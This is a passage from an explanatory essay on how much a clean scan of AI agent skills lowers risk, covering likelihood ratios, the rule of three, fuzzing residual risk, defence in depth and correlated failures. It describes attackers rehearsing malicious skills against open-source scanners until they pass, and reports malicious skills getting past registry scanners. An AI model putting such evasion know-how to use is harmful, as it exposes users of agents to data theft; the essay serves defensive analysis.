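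Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a result on their benchmark state the benchmark's release, the data split, what the detector read, the detector's configuration and the measures used. For a commercial scanner, the version and the treatment of failed or partial scans also belong on that list. Truong-Le and colleagues' headline result would then be roughly that Cisco's scanner, at a stated version and without its language model, raised at least one alert on 73 of 80 malicious skills and 33 of 60 benign ones, all from three public collections.

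## How much a clean scan should change the estimate of risk

How much a clean scan should lower the estimate of a skill's risk depends on the scanner's miss rate and false-positive rate. For some scanners, the estimate should barely change, and the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is close to true. For others, the saying is badly wrong, because a clean scan should lower the estimate substantially.

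### Testing the slogan

The slogan is the title of a short note in the medical journal BMJ, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, in which Altman and Bland (1995) criticised doctors for calling clinical trials "negative" when the trials had only failed to find a statistically significant difference. Many of these trials were too small to find one. In their example, researchers compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. Even if the difference they were looking for was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result, yet the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

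By the usual convention, a trial of two identical treatments also has a 5% chance of a significant result. A "negative" result was therefore about as likely whether or not the treatments differed, so it was no evidence either way. Likewise, a clean scan is no evidence if the scanner flags harmless skills as often as malicious ones.

Larger trials and better scanners are another matter. The philosopher Elliott Sober tested the slogan with the law of likelihood, according to which an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes that observation more probable. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, gives the key step in one line. If *e* is an alarm and *h* is the hypothesis that the skill is malicious, then:

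P(*e* | *h*) > P(*e* | not *h*) if and only if P(not *e* | *h*) < P(not *e* | not *h*)

If a scanner flags malicious skills more often than harmless ones, it must also give them clean results less often. So if its alarms are evidence of malice, its clean results are at least some evidence of harmlessness. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, however, SkillFortify flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones, so a clean result on skills like those would be evidence of malice.

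Sober concluded that the slogan is false as it stands but that missing evidence is often weak evidence. His main example is the search for a fossil intermediate between two species. Finding one supports the idea that the species share an ancestor, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it, because the fossil record is so incomplete.

Strevens thinks the slogan has a better defence. How much a failed search counts against the intermediate form depends on the chance of missing a fossil if the form existed, and scientists have no agreed value for that chance. A successful search doesn't have this problem, because a form that never existed leaves no fossils. Similarly, an alarm from ClawHub's static engine looks like strong evidence, because the engine raised no false alarms in Yang and colleagues' tests, but it missed most of the malicious skills. A scanner's miss rate is easier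 to measure than a fossil hunt's, because researchers can run the scanner on skills they know to be malicious.

Statisticians now recommend similar calculations for ordinary research. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) points out that a conventional *p*-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it, and suggests likelihood ratios as one alternative.

### The calculation

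The size of the update follows from counting the skills that pass. The made-up registry of 1,000 skills held 50 malicious ones, and its scanner passed 10 of those and 855 of the 950 harmless ones. Before the scan, the odds that a skill was malicious were 50 to 950. Among the skills that passed, they were 10 to 855. The scanner multiplied the first number by its miss rate (0.2) and the second by the share of harmless skills it passes (0.9). In general:

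odds after a clean scan = odds before × miss rate ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

The factor here is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. A factor of 1 means a clean scan doesn't change the estimate of risk, and a factor near 0 means it lowers the estimate to almost nothing.

For a real case, the calculation needs a prior, the estimate of risk before the scan. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 1 in 627. Yang and colleagues found no scanner at either registry, so 1 in 627 is roughly the right prior for a skill that nobody has scanned.

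Suppose skill-vetter, running on Qwen3.6, scans all of them with the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured, a recall of 93.0% and a false positive rate of 6.3%. The factor is 0.070 ÷ 0.937, or about 0.075. The scanner would pass about 11 of the malicious skills and 92,000 of the harmless ones, so the risk for a skill that passes is about 1 in 8,400. It would also flag about 146 malicious skills and 6,200 harmless ones, so even with this scanner, only about 1 in 43 flagged skills would be malicious.

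ClawHub's static engine had a recall of 7.4% and no false alarms, so its factor is 0.926 ÷ 1. A clean result would lower the risk only from 1 in 627 to 1 in 677, although both scanners would print much the same reassuring message.

The risk that remains after a clean scan depends as much on how common malicious skills are in the registry (the prior) as on the scanner. Koi counted the malicious skills on ClawHub twice in February 2026 and got about 12% and just under 8%, so 10% is a reasonable prior for that registry at its worst. The table gives the chance that one skill is malicious, and the chance that at least one of 50 installed skills is malicious if each skill is an independent draw.

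| | Before any scan | All clean, skill-vetter | All clean, ClawHub's engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, prior of 1 in 627 | 0.16% | 0.012% | 0.15% |
| 50 skills, prior of 1 in 627 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 7.1% |
| One skill, prior of 10% | 10% | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| 50 skills, prior of 10% | 99.5% | 34% | 99.3% |

With the 10% prior, someone who installed 50 skills would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one malicious skill, even if the best scanner in Yang and colleagues' study had passed all 50.

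### Campaigns and matching populations

Attackers publish in bulk, so real skills are not independent draws. *MalSkillBench* (2026) finds that 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86.3%) deliver the attack in the same way. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from that collection, only 193 skills remained. Clustering makes it less likely that a user has at least one malicious skill, but more likely that a user who has one has several. The chance of having at least one still can't exceed 50 times the single-skill risk. For skills that skill-vetter passed, that limit is 0.6% in the second row of the table and 41% in the last.

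Clustering also makes a scanner's miss rate depend heavily on a few campaigns. A single actor published 85 of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills from one template, with 26 identical lines in each. A scanner that recognises the template catches more than half of the 157, while one that doesn't can catch at most 46%.

The miss rate and the prior should therefore describe the same kind of skill, and in the calculation above they don't quite match. The 93.0% comes from seven datasets combined, most of them made up of skills that researchers constructed. One of the seven, MalWild, contains 95 skills from Liu and colleagues that Yang and colleagues accepted as malicious, and 34 that they relabelled as benign. AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 caught 79.8% of the malicious skills overall, but its F1 score on MalWild was 0.159. Given the numbers of malicious and benign skills in MalWild, that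 score means it caught only 9 to 11 of the 95.

AI-Infra-Guard's overall figures give a factor of about 0.22. Using its miss rate on MalWild, and assuming the same false-positive rate, the factor is between 0.95 and 0.98. A clean result from that set-up would provide almost no evidence about the skills that Liu and colleagues found on real registries.

### An attacker who can rehearse

A scanner's miss rate is measured mostly on malicious skills that weren't designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker scans a skill privately and revises it until the result is clean, then publishes it. All six scanners in Yang and colleagues' study have published source code, so an attacker can run them as often as needed without anyone noticing.

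If every attacker does this and succeeds, the miss rate is 1, whatever recall the scanner had in tests. With skill-vetter's false-positive rate, the factor becomes 1 ÷ 0.937, or about 1.07. A clean result then slightly raises the estimated risk, from 1 in 627 to 1 in 587, because the scanner still flags some honest authors but no attackers.

In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it got malicious skills past every scanner it tested, including those protecting ClawHub and skills.sh.

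Most attackers may not bother to rehearse. If 10% of malicious skills come from authors who do, and the rest get past skill-vetter 7% of the time, the overall miss rate is 16.3%, and a skill that passes has a risk of about 1 in 3,600. That is much lower than the 1 in 627 risk before the scan, but more than twice the 1 in 8,400 calculated from the test results. About 61% of the malicious skills that pass would come from authors who rehearsed. If half of malicious skills came from such authors, the risk after a clean scan would be about 1 in 1,100.

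Nobody has measured what share of attackers rehearse against a scanner. Liu and colleagues classed only 10 of the 157 malicious skills they studied as advanced, and 25 used no evasion. This is weak evidence that attackers won't rehearse, since the two registries had no scanner. The share who do has probably risen since registries began scanning and showing the results to users.

A scanner that attackers can defeat may still be worth running, because it stops careless attackers and slows the others down, which reduces the number of malicious skills in the registry. But that benefit belongs in the prior. A user who has already allowed for it there shouldn't lower the estimate of risk again because a particular skill passed.

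A clean result is more informative if a registry rescans the same files months later with new rules or a new model than it was on the first day. Attackers can test their files only against scanners that exist before publication, so they had no chance to adjust them to the newer version. Publishing an update gives them another chance to do this.

### The rule of three

People also draw confidence from repetition, such as a hundred clean scans or a thousand tests without a crash. For such cases, statisticians use the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event happens in none of *n* trials, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 0 to 3/*n*.

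The rule takes two lines to derive. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

ClawHub's engine raised no false alarms on 591 benign skills, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3/591, or about 0.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 500 of the harmless skills in Liu and colleagues' collection. With 7.4% recall, it would catch about 12 of the malicious ones, so almost all of its alarms would be false. The higher false-positive rate would barely affect clean results, as the factor by which a clean scan multiplies the estimated risk would rise from 0.926 to 0.930.

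The rule requires trials that are independent, have the same underlying rate, and are a fair sample of whatever the conclusion is about. The 591 skills came from several research collections, so the 0.5% limit applies to skills like those, not necessarily to ClawHub's.

The rule also assumes that someone notices the event when it happens. Suppose a company picks 300 skills at random from a registry, examines each one thoroughly and finds no malicious ones. The rule puts the malicious share below 1% with 95% confidence. If the company instead uses a scanner with 7.4% recall, which would detect only 7.4% of the malicious skills in the sample, a clean result raises that limit to 1% ÷ 0.074, or about 13.5%. This is higher than the share Koi counted on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc attack.

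Scanning one skill 300 times does not produce 300 independent trials. A scanner with fixed rules returns the same answer every time, so the 300 scans amount to one trial. A scanner that uses a language model may vary, but its runs share the same instructions and training. At best, 300 clean runs show that the next run has less than a 1% chance of flagging this skill, and the chance that the skill is malicious could still be higher than that.

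If skill-vetter's errors were independent from one run to the next, a second clean scan would reduce the risk from 1 in 8,400 to about 1 in 112,000, but if it misses the same skills every time, a second scan would leave the risk unchanged. A language-model scanner presumably falls somewhere between these two cases. Whether a different scanner would make a better second check depends on whether the two tend to miss the same skills.

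### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers face the same question on a much larger scale when they use fuzzing, which means running a program on automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer can try thousands of inputs per second. If it runs for a week without a crash, the testers want to know how much risk is left.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next input triggers a bug when none has appeared so far. If the fuzzer generates each input independently, the rule of three applies directly, so a million inputs without a crash put the residual risk below 3 in a million, with 95% confidence.

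This number is less comforting than it looks because it is a risk per input. At 1,000 inputs per second, an attacker can run another million in about 17 minutes. If the true risk were 3 in a million, those inputs would trigger a bug about three times on average.

The rule of three also ignores something that testers can observe, which is whether the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program. Marcel Böhme's framework *STADS* (2018) treats testing like an ecologist's search for new species. An ecologist who has seen many species only once should expect to find more, and a tester whose fuzzer has reached many parts of the program only once should expect it to reach others. The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number:

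estimated rate of new discoveries = parts of the program reached exactly once ÷ number of inputs

If a scan runs a million inputs and 20 parts of the program are each reached by exactly one of them, the estimated chance that the next input reaches new code is 20 in a million. This is a cautious upper limit on the residual risk, since most inputs that reach new code do not reveal a bug.

The estimate can be far too high, because reaching one part of a program often means reaching hundreds of others. Lee and Böhme constructed an example in which the estimate is 0.04 after 99 inputs. The hundredth input takes a long path through untouched code, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They propose counting the inputs that reached something unique instead of the parts themselves. With this method, the estimate in the example rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight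 real programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of the old one's.

The estimate of risk can also be too low. Many modern fuzzers track which inputs reach new code and generate more like them, so the chance of finding a bug changes during the run. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the residual risk for these fuzzers.

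Testers may also stop when the fuzzer no longer reaches new code, but *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on that. In runs of up to 72 hours, code coverage stayed largely flat after the first six hours, while measures of bug discovery kept changing. Some bugs appear only when code the fuzzer has already reached runs with unusual values, so an estimate that counts only new code would miss them.

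### Long clean records

In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), such an estimate gives the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, provided the attacker has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. It doesn't cover a better-equipped attacker or one who isn't using a fuzzer.

The same condition limits what people can infer from software that has run for years without trouble. A long clean record shows that the methods already used on it have mostly run out of bugs to find. When someone applies a new method, the count of trials in the rule of three starts again from close to zero. Some earlier trials still count, because the old methods would have found some of the same bugs.

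Code can pass earlier checks and still contain bugs. Claude found two bugs in the Lean version of zlib, which had already passed the original test suite, and human reviewers had overlooked a bug in an Android audio driver. AI systems keep improving at reading code, so a clean record from before their use deserves less weight than its length suggests.

New detection methods also find malicious skills that registries' earlier checks missed. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that combines a language model with formal rules. The detector flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and reviewers confirmed that 400 of those were malicious. Of the 400, 262 were previously undisclosed cases on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, three registries that already had security checks. Until then, anyone who relied on the lack of reports would have had no reason to avoid those skills.

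### When nobody knows the prior

These calculations need a prior, and nobody knows what share of skills is malicious. Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. They first searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and treated the 94,093 without any as probably benign, so a prior based on their count already depends on the results of a scan.

They then ran the other 4,287 in a sandbox for up to 60 seconds each and reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious. In a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, about 78 more attacks would raise the prior to about 1 in 420. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't fired within the 60 seconds. If every one of those hid an attack, which seems unlikely, the prior would be about 1 in 24. Counting only the 95 skills that Yang and colleagues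 accepted as malicious would lower the prior to about 1 in 1,040.

Estimates for a single registry also differ. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's figure that the ClawHavoc attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. Koi counted a similar number, but it made up under 8% of the registry. The share depended on the day of the count because ClawHub was growing so quickly.

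The objection holds for the final risk but not for the factor, which depends only on the scanner's error rates. A registry could publish each scanner's factor, along with the test used to measure it, and let users supply their own prior. Someone installing a colleague's skill would start with a much lower prior than someone installing one from an account created yesterday. If the prior comes from a registry that has already removed the skills its scanner flagged, the user shouldn't apply that scanner's factor again.

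A user can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose a company will install a skill only if the chance of malice is below 1 in 1,000. A clean result from skill-vetter is enough if the prior is below about 1 in 76. Liu and colleagues' figure and the corrected 1 in 420 meet that condition, but 1 in 24 and 10% don't. A clean result from ClawHub's engine is enough only if the prior is below 1 in 926, which Liu and colleagues' figure is not. The company only needs to know whether the prior is above or below the threshold.

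Strevens' point about fossils is harder to answer, because the miss rate is also uncertain. Researchers can measure it on known attacks, but they don't know how skilled the next attacker will be. If attackers can practise against the scanner, the cautious choice is to assume a miss rate close to 1 and give a clean result almost no weight.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, suggests another use for missing evidence when the probabilities are unclear. Geologists who study the distant past often argue from absence even where they had little chance of finding anything. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating the assumptions connected to their hypothesis. A clean scan can be useful in the same way if it prompts someone to check whether the scanner read every file and whether anyone has tested it on the kinds of attack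 that worry them.

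## Defence in depth: the idea and its arithmetic

Someone who can't rely on a clean scan still has to decide how to use the skill. The usual advice is to add other controls, so that a miss by the scanner doesn't end in disaster. Security engineers call this defence in depth. The common argument for it is that three mediocre controls together make a very good one, because the chance of all three failing is the product of their individual failure rates. That calculation is correct only if the controls fail independently.

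### Where the idea comes from

Defence in depth was originally a military term. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Defense in depth (computing)* describes the tactic as using layers of defence to reduce the impact of an attack, instead of concentrating only on preventing it. An army with several lines expects to lose the first one sometimes, and uses the time this gains.

Engineers brought the concept into nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later set it out in detail. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes five levels, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails.

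| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Accident management, additional equipment |
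| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

Prevention has priority, because a plant that has left its normal state is harder to predict. But the IAEA considers dismissing the emergency plans inconsistent with defence in depth, even if the first four levels should be enough. Having several levels also doesn't justify running a plant with one missing. The report calls the independence of the levels "a key element". The scheme is still in use, and the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors.

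In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason argued that a disaster in a well-defended system needs several causes at once, which together open a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defences. This became the Swiss cheese model, which Reason developed over about ten years with direct influence from John Wreathall, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020). *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes each defence as a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from mistakes by the people on the spot, while others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers and may lie dormant for years.

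*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the model emphasises randomness over deliberate action. This seriously limits its use in security, because an attacker looks for the place where the holes line up.

The glossary entry *defense-in-depth*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the current official definition for information systems. It describes a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to create "variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization". The definition doesn't cover whether the barriers should be independent or what should happen when one fails, so a company with three similar scanners, and staff to run them, could arguably meet it.

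### What counts as defence in depth

A layer is one control that can stop an attack or limit its harm at a particular point. Defence in depth here means using several layers of different kinds, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm.

Redundancy is a narrower idea. It means having spare components for the same job, such as the four engines of a Boeing 747, which can fly relatively safely on one. Diversity means doing the same job in different ways. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a paper on aircraft safety, distinguishes two forms of diversity. In design diversity, the components have the same function but different designs. In functional diversity, they also use different inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and GPS.

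Running the same scanner three times is redundancy. Pairing a scanner that uses fixed rules with one that uses a language model is design diversity. Adding a sandbox, which watches what the skill does instead of reading its files, is functional diversity. All of these are forms of detection, so if they all miss the step in the spreadsheet skill that uploads the user's file, nothing else will stop the upload.

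The IAEA treats redundancy and diversity as ways to make the safety systems within one level reliable. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes a similar distinction about the physical barriers around a nuclear site. The barriers all help to detect or delay an intruder, but someone still has to respond. Having several barriers therefore provides redundancy for detection and delay, but it is not defence in depth as nuclear safety engineers use the term.

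A scanner, a permission limit and a backup act at different points. The scanner can stop the user from installing the spreadsheet skill. If the scanner misses the skill, a limit on which addresses the agent may contact can block the upload. A backup would help a great deal against a skill that deleted the file, but it doesn't help against this one, because the user still has the file and the harm is that a stranger has it too.

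Secure design removes the hazard. If the agent summarises spreadsheets on a machine with no network connection, there is no upload to detect or block. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and prefer eliminating hazards. Their experience is mainly with physical systems, where a manufacturer can sometimes replace a dangerous material with a harmless one. But an agent often needs the dangerous ability to do its job. To answer email, for example, it must be able to send messages.

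### Fewer breaches and cheaper breaches

Some layers lower the chance of a breach, and others lower its cost. The difference shows up in the expected loss:

expected loss = chance of an attack × chance that the attack gets through × loss if it does

As a made-up example, suppose a user has a 5% chance over a year of choosing a skill that wipes files, and that redoing the lost work would cost £10,000. A scanner would miss 20% of such skills. A backup would reduce the cost to £500, for the time spent restoring the files.

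| | No backup | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner that misses everything | £500 | £25 |
| Scanner that misses 20% | £100 | £5 |

The backup cuts the expected loss by 95% in both rows because it works even if nobody recognises the skill as malicious. A second scanner with the same weaknesses as the first would add no protection in the top row. The best reason to include layers that limit damage is that they don't depend on detection, and this holds however good the scanner is.

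A backup helps only if the attack cannot reach it and the harm is reversible, so it cannot undo the theft of a document. Permission limits are more versatile because they can lower both the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does if it succeeds. For example, limiting which outside addresses the agent can contact may block an upload entirely, while restricting the agent to one folder confines a successful attack to that folder.

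### The multiplication rule

The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, illustrated the rule with a car with separate brake circuits. If each circuit has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and the circuits fail independently, a car with two circuits has a 1 in 100 chance of losing both, and a car with three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them all.

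The same calculation applies to three layers that each miss 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer, 10 of those get past the second, and 1 gets past the third.

To see what this assumes, let M₁, M₂ and M₃ stand for a miss by each layer. The probability that the second layer misses an attack, given that the first has missed it, is by definition:

P(M₂ | M₁) = P(M₁ and M₂) ÷ P(M₁)

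Multiplying both sides by P(M₁) gives the chance that both miss. Repeating the step for the third layer gives the general rule:

P(all three miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

The probability that all three layers miss an attack is always the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the probability that each later layer misses, given that the earlier ones did. If the layers are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, so each conditional probability equals that layer's ordinary miss rate. Only then does a miss rate of 0.1 per layer give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

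The result can be very different if the layers don't fail independently. The table follows 1,000 attacks through three layers, each of which misses exactly 10% of them when tested alone.

| | Pass the first layer | Pass the first two | Pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Partly shared weaknesses | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Identical weaknesses | 100 | 100 | 100 |

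In the middle row, the second layer misses half of the attacks that passed the first, plus 50 of the other 900, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The third misses 80% of the attacks that passed both. Someone who tested the layers separately would measure the same three miss rates in every row, although the number of successful attacks ranges from 1 to 100. It could be zero if each layer caught everything the others missed. Independence is therefore neither the best case nor the worst, and the separate miss rates don't show whether the layers are independent.

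Engineers like the rule because it supports claims they could not easily test. In Downer's example, a component fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so two independent ones fail together with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The engineer gets that figure without testing the pair. The IAEA likewise notes that with several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, which operators can confirm from past experience.

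Testing the layers together is more practical for AI agents than for aircraft. If about 3,000 test attacks all fail, the rule of three puts the combined miss rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That is a lot of testing, but much less than an aircraft maker would need to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The result holds even if the layers don't fail independently, but it applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

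Even if the figure of 1 in 1,000 is correct, it is the chance of success per attempt, like the residual risk in fuzzing. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Extra layers can also add false alarms. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 10% of harmless skills, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If they all block the same harmless skills, the total stays at 10%. So layers that share errors stop fewer attacks but also block fewer harmless skills. Backups add no false alarms, because they don't block anything.

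### Safeguards that add complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding warnings and safeguards fails in technologies that combine two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. In a system with both, accidents are inevitable, or "normal". Safeguards are extra parts, so they add interactions and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown.

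An extra component can raise the risk even if the components don't interact in unexpected ways. Downer gives the example of a plane that needs only one working engine but has deliberately bad ones. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing all power. Boeing reached the same conclusion for its 777, using very different probabilities. A security tool with full access to the user's files presents a similar trade-off, because an attacker might take over the tool.

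Leveson and colleagues accept that redundancy adds complexity but reject Perrow's broader conclusion. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, and airliners crash very rarely. He put manufacturing in the lowest-risk group, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Leveson and colleagues think he was wrong to classify whole industries instead of particular designs. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake.

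A good record doesn't prove that the defences work, however. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that a history of near misses with nuclear weapons could reflect either strong defences or luck.

Reason instead replies that complex systems probably contain more hidden faults, but simpler ones have fewer defences, so it takes fewer faults to cause an accident. He also concedes that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it. Researchers who study organisations with unusually good safety records are more optimistic. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises their view that multiple independent channels of communication and decision-making can produce a highly reliable whole.

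Perrow's objection seems strongest against layers that exchange information or control one another, and weak against simple, separate ones. For example, a backup on a disk the agent can't reach hardly interacts with anything, while a chain of language-model reviewers that read each other's reports has many more ways to go wrong.

### Backups that make people careless

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might be working for terrorists. Guards might also relax because they expect their colleagues to deal with any trouble, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel well protected might take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

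Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a launch in unusually cold weather. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. In the passages that Farnam Street quotes, Sagan says four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer supported a delay until an official reminded them of the second seal. The cold disabled both seals. Other scholars blame pressure to launch or NASA's habit of accepting known problems, but the managers' change of mind is good evidence that the backup contributed.

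Airlines have made a similar mistake. According to Downer, they considered the loss of all four engines on a 747 so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault, until volcanic ash stopped all four in 1982.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan has given a warning, not a case against more guards. The result depends on how much guards shirk, which nobody had measured. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are 84% effective together, but six are useless. If each extra guard instead lowers it by 5% of its current value, five guards are about 99% effective together. Adding guards can also make each one more effective, since people who expect to win are less likely to run away. A larger force can require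 that nobody does critical work alone, and one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. When the guard force grew faster than managers' ability to supervise it, security rose at first and then fell, because more terrorists could infiltrate the force. The fall disappeared when supervision grew along with the force. Shirking alone wasted guards but didn't reduce security, partly because Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness never fell below 55%, so enough new guards could always make up for the shirking.

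In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) considers redundancy, as Sagan discusses it, to be of little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. Sagan's concern about shirking also applies less to defence in depth than to redundancy, because the concern is about people who share a job. Adding a scanner doesn't make a backup less reliable, but it can make the people around these controls less careful. A reviewer may skip reading a skill that a scanner has passed, and a user may connect an agent to a bank account because the agent runs in a sandbox. If a new layer reduces the chance of a breach to a tenth of what it was, and the user responds by exposing ten times as much money, the expected loss is unchanged.

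Organisations can test how strongly people respond in this way. Bunn recommends exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site, with the number of guards varied enough to show whether extra guards help. A company could do the same with its agents by sending harmless mock attacks through the whole arrangement, including the people who approve skills and grant permissions.

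## When layers fail together

By the multiplication rule, three layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1 in 1,000 if they fail independently. People who recommend layers rarely check whether they do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. Even if the layers fail independently on those, about 5% of all attacks get through, which is fifty times the 0.1% predicted by multiplying the three miss rates. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would hardly change this, and neither would making the first three perfect against all other attacks. Even if the blind spot covered only 0.1% of attacks, about 2 in 1,000 would get through, double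 the predicted rate.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because several layers fail for the same reason. They often describe it with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from the shared cause. Here it is 5% ÷ 10%, or one half.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Software engineers once hoped that separating the teams would make the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

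Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

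If *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ are the failure rates of the versions, independence implies that

P(no version fails) = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₂₇)

A similar expression gives the chance that exactly one version fails, and the remainder is the chance that two or more fail together. If failures were independent, the measured failure rates would predict about 126 such tests in the million. There were 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed at once. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

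Copying is an unlikely explanation, since every shared fault turned up at both universities. The programmers had misunderstood the same things. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of those two cases. This made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first version also failed all 37 of those.

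The experiment used a single problem and short programs, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. But the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately.

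The extra versions still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions that voted were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups did considerably worse than some single versions, so the average doesn't guarantee that any particular group is reliable. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits a later researcher, Hatton, with showing that using several versions can bring useful gains even if they aren't independent.

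### Shared difficulty

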